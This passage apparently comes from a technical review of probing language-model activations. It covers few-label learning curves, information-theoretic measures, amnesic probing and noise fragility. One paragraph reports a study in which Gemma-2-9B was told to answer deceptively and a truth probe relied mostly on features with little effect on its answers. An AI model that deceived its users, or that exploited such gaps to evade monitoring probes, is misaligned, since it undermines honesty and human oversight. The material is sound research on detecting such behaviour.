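| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Caught, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Caught, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
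| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A simple calculation explains why extra negatives help and why the benefit is limited. Consider a probe that uses the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation. If σ² is the variance of the activations along some direction, the variance of the estimated difference is

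$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where n<sub>+</sub> and n<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.40σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.20σ², the same as with ten of each. For this probe, unlimited negatives are therefore worth at most a doubling of the positives. A logistic regression might gain more, because it can also learn from the negatives which directions vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

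A doubling raises AUROC more where the learning curve is steeper. This fits the e-mail results, where the gain disappears at 50 to 150 positives. On MASK, however, the probes still caught 4 percentage points more positives at those sizes, so someone who needs few false alarms may still benefit.

The bottom row of the table gives results for probes trained on e-mails and tested on detecting spam in text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, the unbalanced training set slightly raised AUROC but lowered the share of spam caught. With more positives, it lowered both. Tyagi and Heimersheim call these results inconclusive. One possible reason is that a probe trained on many ordinary e-mails learns what ordinary e-mails look like, which helps less with text messages.

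A developer might treat all unlabelled traffic as negative instead of checking it. If one conversation in a thousand is positive, 1,750 unchecked conversations would contain about two positives mislabelled as negative, which could do real damage when there are only three known positives.

Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o-mini to write extra spam as positives. They report in the text that doubling the number of positives worked best for the five best probes, and in a figure caption that tripling worked best on average across 13 probes, so both may be correct. The best factor clearly depended on the probe. SAE probes continued to improve with 10 or 20 times as many positives, while probes that compare a message with the average of each class got much worse. The researchers read some of the generated e-mails and found that several were very similar to each other.

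### Ten pairs of compliance cases

With so few examples, a method with nothing to tune might do better than logistic regression. Sadhu and colleagues expected this when they built a detector for violations of written rules, such as a limit on how long a company may store personal data. Their detector uses the direction between the average activations of compliant and violating cases:

$$\hat d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{compliant}} - \bar a_{\text{violating}}}{\|\bar a_{\text{compliant}} - \bar a_{\text{violating}}\|}$$

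The detector scores a new case by taking the dot product of its activation vector with this direction. The researchers tested the detector on Llama-3.2-1B in 20 areas of regulation.

On average over the 20 areas, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights did at least as well as the simpler difference-in-averages detector at every training-set size from 2 to 200 pairs, so the simpler detector did not show the expected advantage. At ten pairs, logistic regression led by an average of 0.003 AUROC. This makes sense because, with equal numbers of each class, an extremely strong penalty makes logistic regression point in the direction of the difference in averages, so a well-tuned logistic regression can behave like the simpler detector when that works best. The smallest area had only about 29 pairs available for training, so the comparison at the largest sizes is based on less data than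 200 pairs in every area.

The detector's learning curve rises quickly, with an AUROC of 0.888 for 2 pairs, 0.939 for 10, 0.947 for 20 and 0.952 for all the available pairs. Random directions averaged 0.71 rather than 0.5, because the researchers used additional labelled pairs to choose the layer and gave random directions the same choice. A direction that separates positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914 without any training on compliance, so the detector needs more than two pairs to beat it.

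The curve was very different when the researchers tested the detector on a dataset that it hadn't trained on. They combined the other ten datasets in a collection of compliance and safety data, and averaged the results over all eleven choices of test set:

| Training pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 in total | 0.556 |
| 20 in total | 0.615 |
| 10 from each dataset, about 100 in total | 0.707 |
| All available pairs | 0.728 |

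Random directions scored 0.557, so training the detector on ten pairs in total was no use on a new dataset, though ten pairs from a given area were nearly enough for that area. This fits Checkervarty's finding about coverage.

Sadhu and colleagues also removed the rule from every case and retrained the detector. Its average AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955, so the detector had learned to recognise cases that sound like violations, without using the rule.

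### Model size and layers

Tyagi and Heimersheim drew learning curves for spam probes on Qwen3 models of several sizes. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, especially in the range from 1 to 10, but on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than the 4-billion-parameter one. They used only one layer per model, so some of the differences may come from how well that layer suited the task. Wu and Wei's scaling laws, which cover more tasks and far more labels, also predict that probes on larger models need fewer labels.

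Other comparisons between models use final scores. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether probes could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on 67 datasets. The probes succeeded on 13% of the datasets with the weakest of 25 models, Pythia-14m, and on 94% with the best, Qwen3-14B. Model size was the best predictor of success. On the compliance task, by contrast, Sadhu and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.964 for twelve models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Models with such similar final scores could still need very different numbers of labels, as the section on label savings showed.

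The choice of probe can also change which model looks best. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports on probes that predict how well someone writes in a language they are learning. Averaged over layers and probes, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion, but only because linear regression did unusually badly. Without it, the larger model was ahead by 0.002. On new data, the best model changed irregularly from layer to layer.

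Researchers usually choose the layer to probe at one training-set size and then use it for the whole curve. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma because the baselines did best there with up to 1,024 labels, and they used it at every size down to 2. Tillman and Mossing used a layer three-quarters of the way through GPT-4o in all their main comparisons. If another layer is better with ten labels, probes could do better at that size than these curves show. Checking this requires a separate learning curve for each layer.

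## Does needing few labels mean that the model encodes the property?

A representation that lets a probe detect spam from ten labels is useful for building a spam filter. Whether the language model also "encodes" spam depends on what "encodes" means. On one common definition, every layer of every model encodes a property equally well, however many labels a probe needs.

### Why probing might not favour any representation

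*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this case in four steps. Here, S is a sentence, R is its representation and T is the label.

1. To ask how much R tells us about T is to ask for their mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows R.
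2. A probe's expected loss equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative amount for the errors in its probabilities. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is.
3. No function of the sentence can tell us more about the label than the sentence does, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). This is the data-processing inequality.
4. If no two sentences have the same representation, someone with R could work out S. The same inequality then gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

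BERT therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. An unrestricted probe's learning curve would approach the same floor on the text, on BERT's activations, and on those of an untrained network that keeps different sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

The assumption that each sentence has a unique representation looks like the weak point. The justification is that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share exactly the same vector. This ignores rounding, but rounding could only lose information, so it doesn't support the claim that BERT has more information than the text.

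In their own experiments, probes fell short of this limit. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText's fixed word vectors. A BERT vector determines its word, so in theory it can't contain less information about the part of speech than the fastText vector does. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, but BERT still had the higher test loss in five of eleven languages and tied in a sixth. In Finnish, with 162,584 labelled words for training, the losses were 0.25 bits for BERT and 0.19 for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the finite training data. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe can do with only ten labels.

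### What a limited learner can extract

The natural reply is to replace mutual information with a measure of how much a limited learner can extract from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues accept that "ease of extraction" is a sensible goal, but found no satisfactory definition of it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the learner's choice of rules. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In principle it contains everything in the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't. They define V-information relative to a set V of allowed prediction rules:

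$$I_V(R \to T) = \min_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(T)\right] - \min_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(T \mid R)\right]$$

The first term is the lowest loss without the representation, and the second is the lowest loss with it. If V contains every logistic regression, V-information is the chance loss minus the lowest loss that a logistic regression could reach with the representation. For example, if the chance loss is 1 bit and the lowest reachable loss is 0.2 bits, V-information is 0.8 bits. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information.

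Processing can increase V-information, as decryption does. In the earlier parity example, the raw bits have 1 bit of V-information about the label for an unrestricted probe and none for a logistic regression, provided the secret string picks out at least two positions. The noisy copy, which is wrong 10% of the time, has 0.53 bits for both probes, so which representation is better depends on V.

V-information doesn't depend on n. Two representations with the same floor have the same V-information, even if one needs a thousand times as many labels to approach it. But estimating V-information takes data, and the estimate Xu and colleagues define fits and scores the rules on the same examples. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred labels could fit those examples almost perfectly, so the estimate would be close to the full uncertainty about the label whatever the representation contained.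 Scoring the probe on held-out examples avoids this problem.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the number of labels part of the definition. Their Bayesian mutual information is

$$I(R \to T \mid D_n) = H(T \mid D_n) - H(T \mid R, D_n)$$

where D<sub>n</sub> is a training set of n labelled examples. Both terms are expected losses on new examples. The first is for a guess based only on how often each label occurred in D<sub>n</sub>, and the second is for the probe trained on D<sub>n</sub>.

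In the made-up spam example from the section on codelength, representations A and B had losses of 0.90 and 0.60 bits with 4 labels. If an uninformed guess has a loss of 1 bit, their Bayesian mutual information is about 0.10 and 0.40 bits. With 32 labels, it is 0.65 and 0.50 bits. The loss of an uninformed guess is the same for every representation, so at any n the measure gives the same ranking as loss. It is essentially a learning curve turned upside down, with zero at the loss of an uninformed guess.

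As the number of labeled examples n grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches the true mutual information if some setting of the probe's weights gives the right probabilities. Otherwise, it approaches V-information. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer it to codelength and SDL because those grow without limit as n increases, although SDL stays bounded if its target loss is above the level where the learning curve flattens out.

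They measured curves at 50 log-spaced sizes, from one labelled word to the whole dataset, in four languages. In English, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText, as the theory predicts for two representations that both identify the word. When probes were trained on few labels to name grammatical relations, fastText had positive values, but BERT and similar models had negative ones, which means their probes did worse than a guess that ignored the representation.

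Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to overfitting in high dimensions. Their probes had only a weak penalty on large weights, and they used the single best-fitting probe instead of averaging over many, as a full Bayesian calculation would. A well-tuned penalty would probably remove most of the effect, since a strong enough one stops the probe from using the representation.

### Different probes can give different rankings

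If the definition includes a learner, someone has to choose which learner to use. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer was better than a representation of the word alone with a linear probe, but not with a small neural network. They took this as a reason to distrust the network, which can memorise more. Pimentel and colleagues instead conclude that the network showed the information was in both representations, and that the linear probe showed only that it was easier to extract from ELMo.

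Even for a linear probe, rescaling a coordinate changes the learning curve if the probe is penalised, and with it the Bayesian mutual information. The V-information doesn't change, because the set of possible linear rules stays the same. A claim that a property is "easy to read" therefore needs to specify the probe, the penalty and the scaling as well as n.

The dependence on the choice of probe matters little for a monitor, because the developer can test the probe they plan to deploy. For claims about the model, the usual argument for linear probes is that the model's later layers could easily use information in that form. A learning curve doesn't test this guess about how the model works. Researchers can at least draw curves for several kinds of probe and check whether the representations rank the same way. If the ranking changes, as it did when one-hot vectors rivalled BERT with simple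 probes, the claim should be about the representation and probe together.

### A fast start can come from a surface cue

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe may also learn something other than the property, such as the identities of words.

A learning curve partly protects against this. The results for random labels and untrained encoders showed that memorising takes many labels, so good performance at n = 10 must come from a pattern that many inputs share.

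However, the shared pattern can be the wrong one, like the digits' colour in the experiments by Marty and colleagues. A steep early curve then reflects how simple that pattern is. A control task doesn't detect this either, because its random labels have no link to the pattern.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much single words can contribute to accuracy. A classifier that used only which words occurred, without a language model, was 86% accurate on a dataset of pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 200 more pairs with milder words, in which context matters more. These pairs are of four types, including ones that change the motive (someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him) and ones that change the person affected.

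Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. On OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, the probes averaged 84.8% and the classifier based on words averaged 59.8%. This rules out memorising the contrasting words, but it is weaker evidence for his conclusion that the model reads moral meaning from context. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant words, and a pretrained model could represent them similarly without combining them with the rest of the sentence. The word-based classifier cannot use that similarity, so pretrained word vectors without context would be a better baseline.

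Learning curves can also show the results of these baselines and transfer tests. If the probe on the full representation needs as many labels as a probe on word vectors, or reaches its target score only on the kinds of text it was trained on, its lead with few labels probably came from a cue that correlates with the property.

### A readable property may be unused

Even if the ranking holds for every sensible probe and no surface cue explains it, the model might not use the property to produce its output. No learning curve can show whether it does. For example, two language models could have identical first 20 layers but different later ones, with only one model using the property in those later layers. Every probe on layer 20 would still have the same learning curve in both.

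To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the last layer's activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered activations.

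They added two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal would do. In the second, they gave the correct labels of the property back to the model and retrained its output layer, to check whether the missing property could account for the damage.

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. (In this setup it could see the word it had to predict.) These are the results, with accuracies in per cent:

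| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

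Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information didn't reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance, though six properties are too few to rule out a strong correlation in either direction.

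The phrase result applies to one layer and one task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about the start and end of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. Removing the phrase information from the middle layers also did more harm in that setting, so BERT may use the information earlier and only carry it along afterwards.

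The results at the top of the table are less reliable. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. The paper then tested two more precise methods that remove only one direction per label. Removing grammatical relations with these methods lowered word accuracy by 7 or 15 points, depending on the method, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT does use these three properties, but much less than the first results suggested.

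They didn't retest phrase boundaries because the data weren't available. The flaw they found can't easily explain that result, because a method that removes too much should exaggerate a property's importance, and here accuracy didn't fall. A more serious doubt is that Elazar and colleagues removed only what a linear classifier could find, and BERT might use the same information in another form.

Controls for such experiments also have problems. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that random directions vary so much in their effect that a single random baseline can make a useful feature look irrelevant. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on how completely it removes the property and how well it preserves everything else, because improving one often worsens the other.

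Later studies of other models have also found that what a probe can read may differ from what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens, but swapping in activations from another image didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, such swaps changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count. A poor learning curve therefore doesn't prove that a part of the model is unimportant.

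*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials in which a language model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer could identify the right value 74% of the time.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a probe for truth on the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that best matched the probe's direction and, separately, the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the contrast was smaller, at 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Some contrast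 is expected because they selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can give most of its weight to features that have little effect on the model's behavior.

### Adding noise when accuracy has saturated

A June 2026 paper by Reblitz-Richardson proposes another measure for comparing representations on which probes are equally accurate. He trains a linear probe on normal activations, adds random noise to the test activations, and finds the "critical noise", which is the smallest noise level at which accuracy drops below 60%. A representation with a low critical noise is fragile.

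For a linear probe, the accuracy with noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate is

$$A(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where m is an example's distance from the probe's decision boundary (negative if the probe gets it wrong) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example were on the correct side at a distance of 1, accuracy would reach 60% at σ ≈ 3.9. Critical noise therefore measures how widely the probe separates the classes.

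He applied it to 37 checkpoints from the early pretraining of OLMo-2 1B. Accuracy on the simpler moral pairs reached about 94% by step 4,000 and barely changed up to step 36,000, while the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Late layers tolerated far more noise than early ones. The Reblitz-Richardson abstract of 9 June presented this difference as a finding about robustness.

The revised paper attributes most of both effects to the scale of the activations, which are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbs late layers much less. After each layer was rescaled, critical noise rose only from 13.8 to 15.0 over those steps, and its ratio between late and early layers at the last step was about 2 instead of 7.

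He fine-tuned the model on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text without moral content, and probe accuracy was 74–75% each time. The one difference that remained with scale removed was in critical noise, which was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for the difference between the repeated statements and the fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91, so the evidence is weak.

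We plot a learning curve by training a new probe for each number of labels, but we measure fragility by changing the test data for a single trained probe. Both measures are better for representations that separate the classes widely, but they can disagree. For example, if we add a coordinate that varies a lot and is unrelated to the label, a probe needs more labels to learn to ignore it, so the learning curve gets worse. Once the probe ignores it, the distance to the probe's boundary is the same as before, and so is the critical noise in raw units.

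Learning curves also offer a simpler way around saturation, by showing accuracy with fewer labels. Two checkpoints that both reach 95% with all the pairs may differ with only ten. Reblitz-Richardson didn't try this, so we don't know whether fragility reveals anything that a learning curve wouldn't.

Measuring fragility doesn't solve the problems of surface cues or unused information either. He points out that a probe relying on a shortcut, such as whether a sentence is about a person, can easily tolerate noise. The noise also goes into saved activations that only the probe reads, so the language model's output can't show whether the model uses the property.
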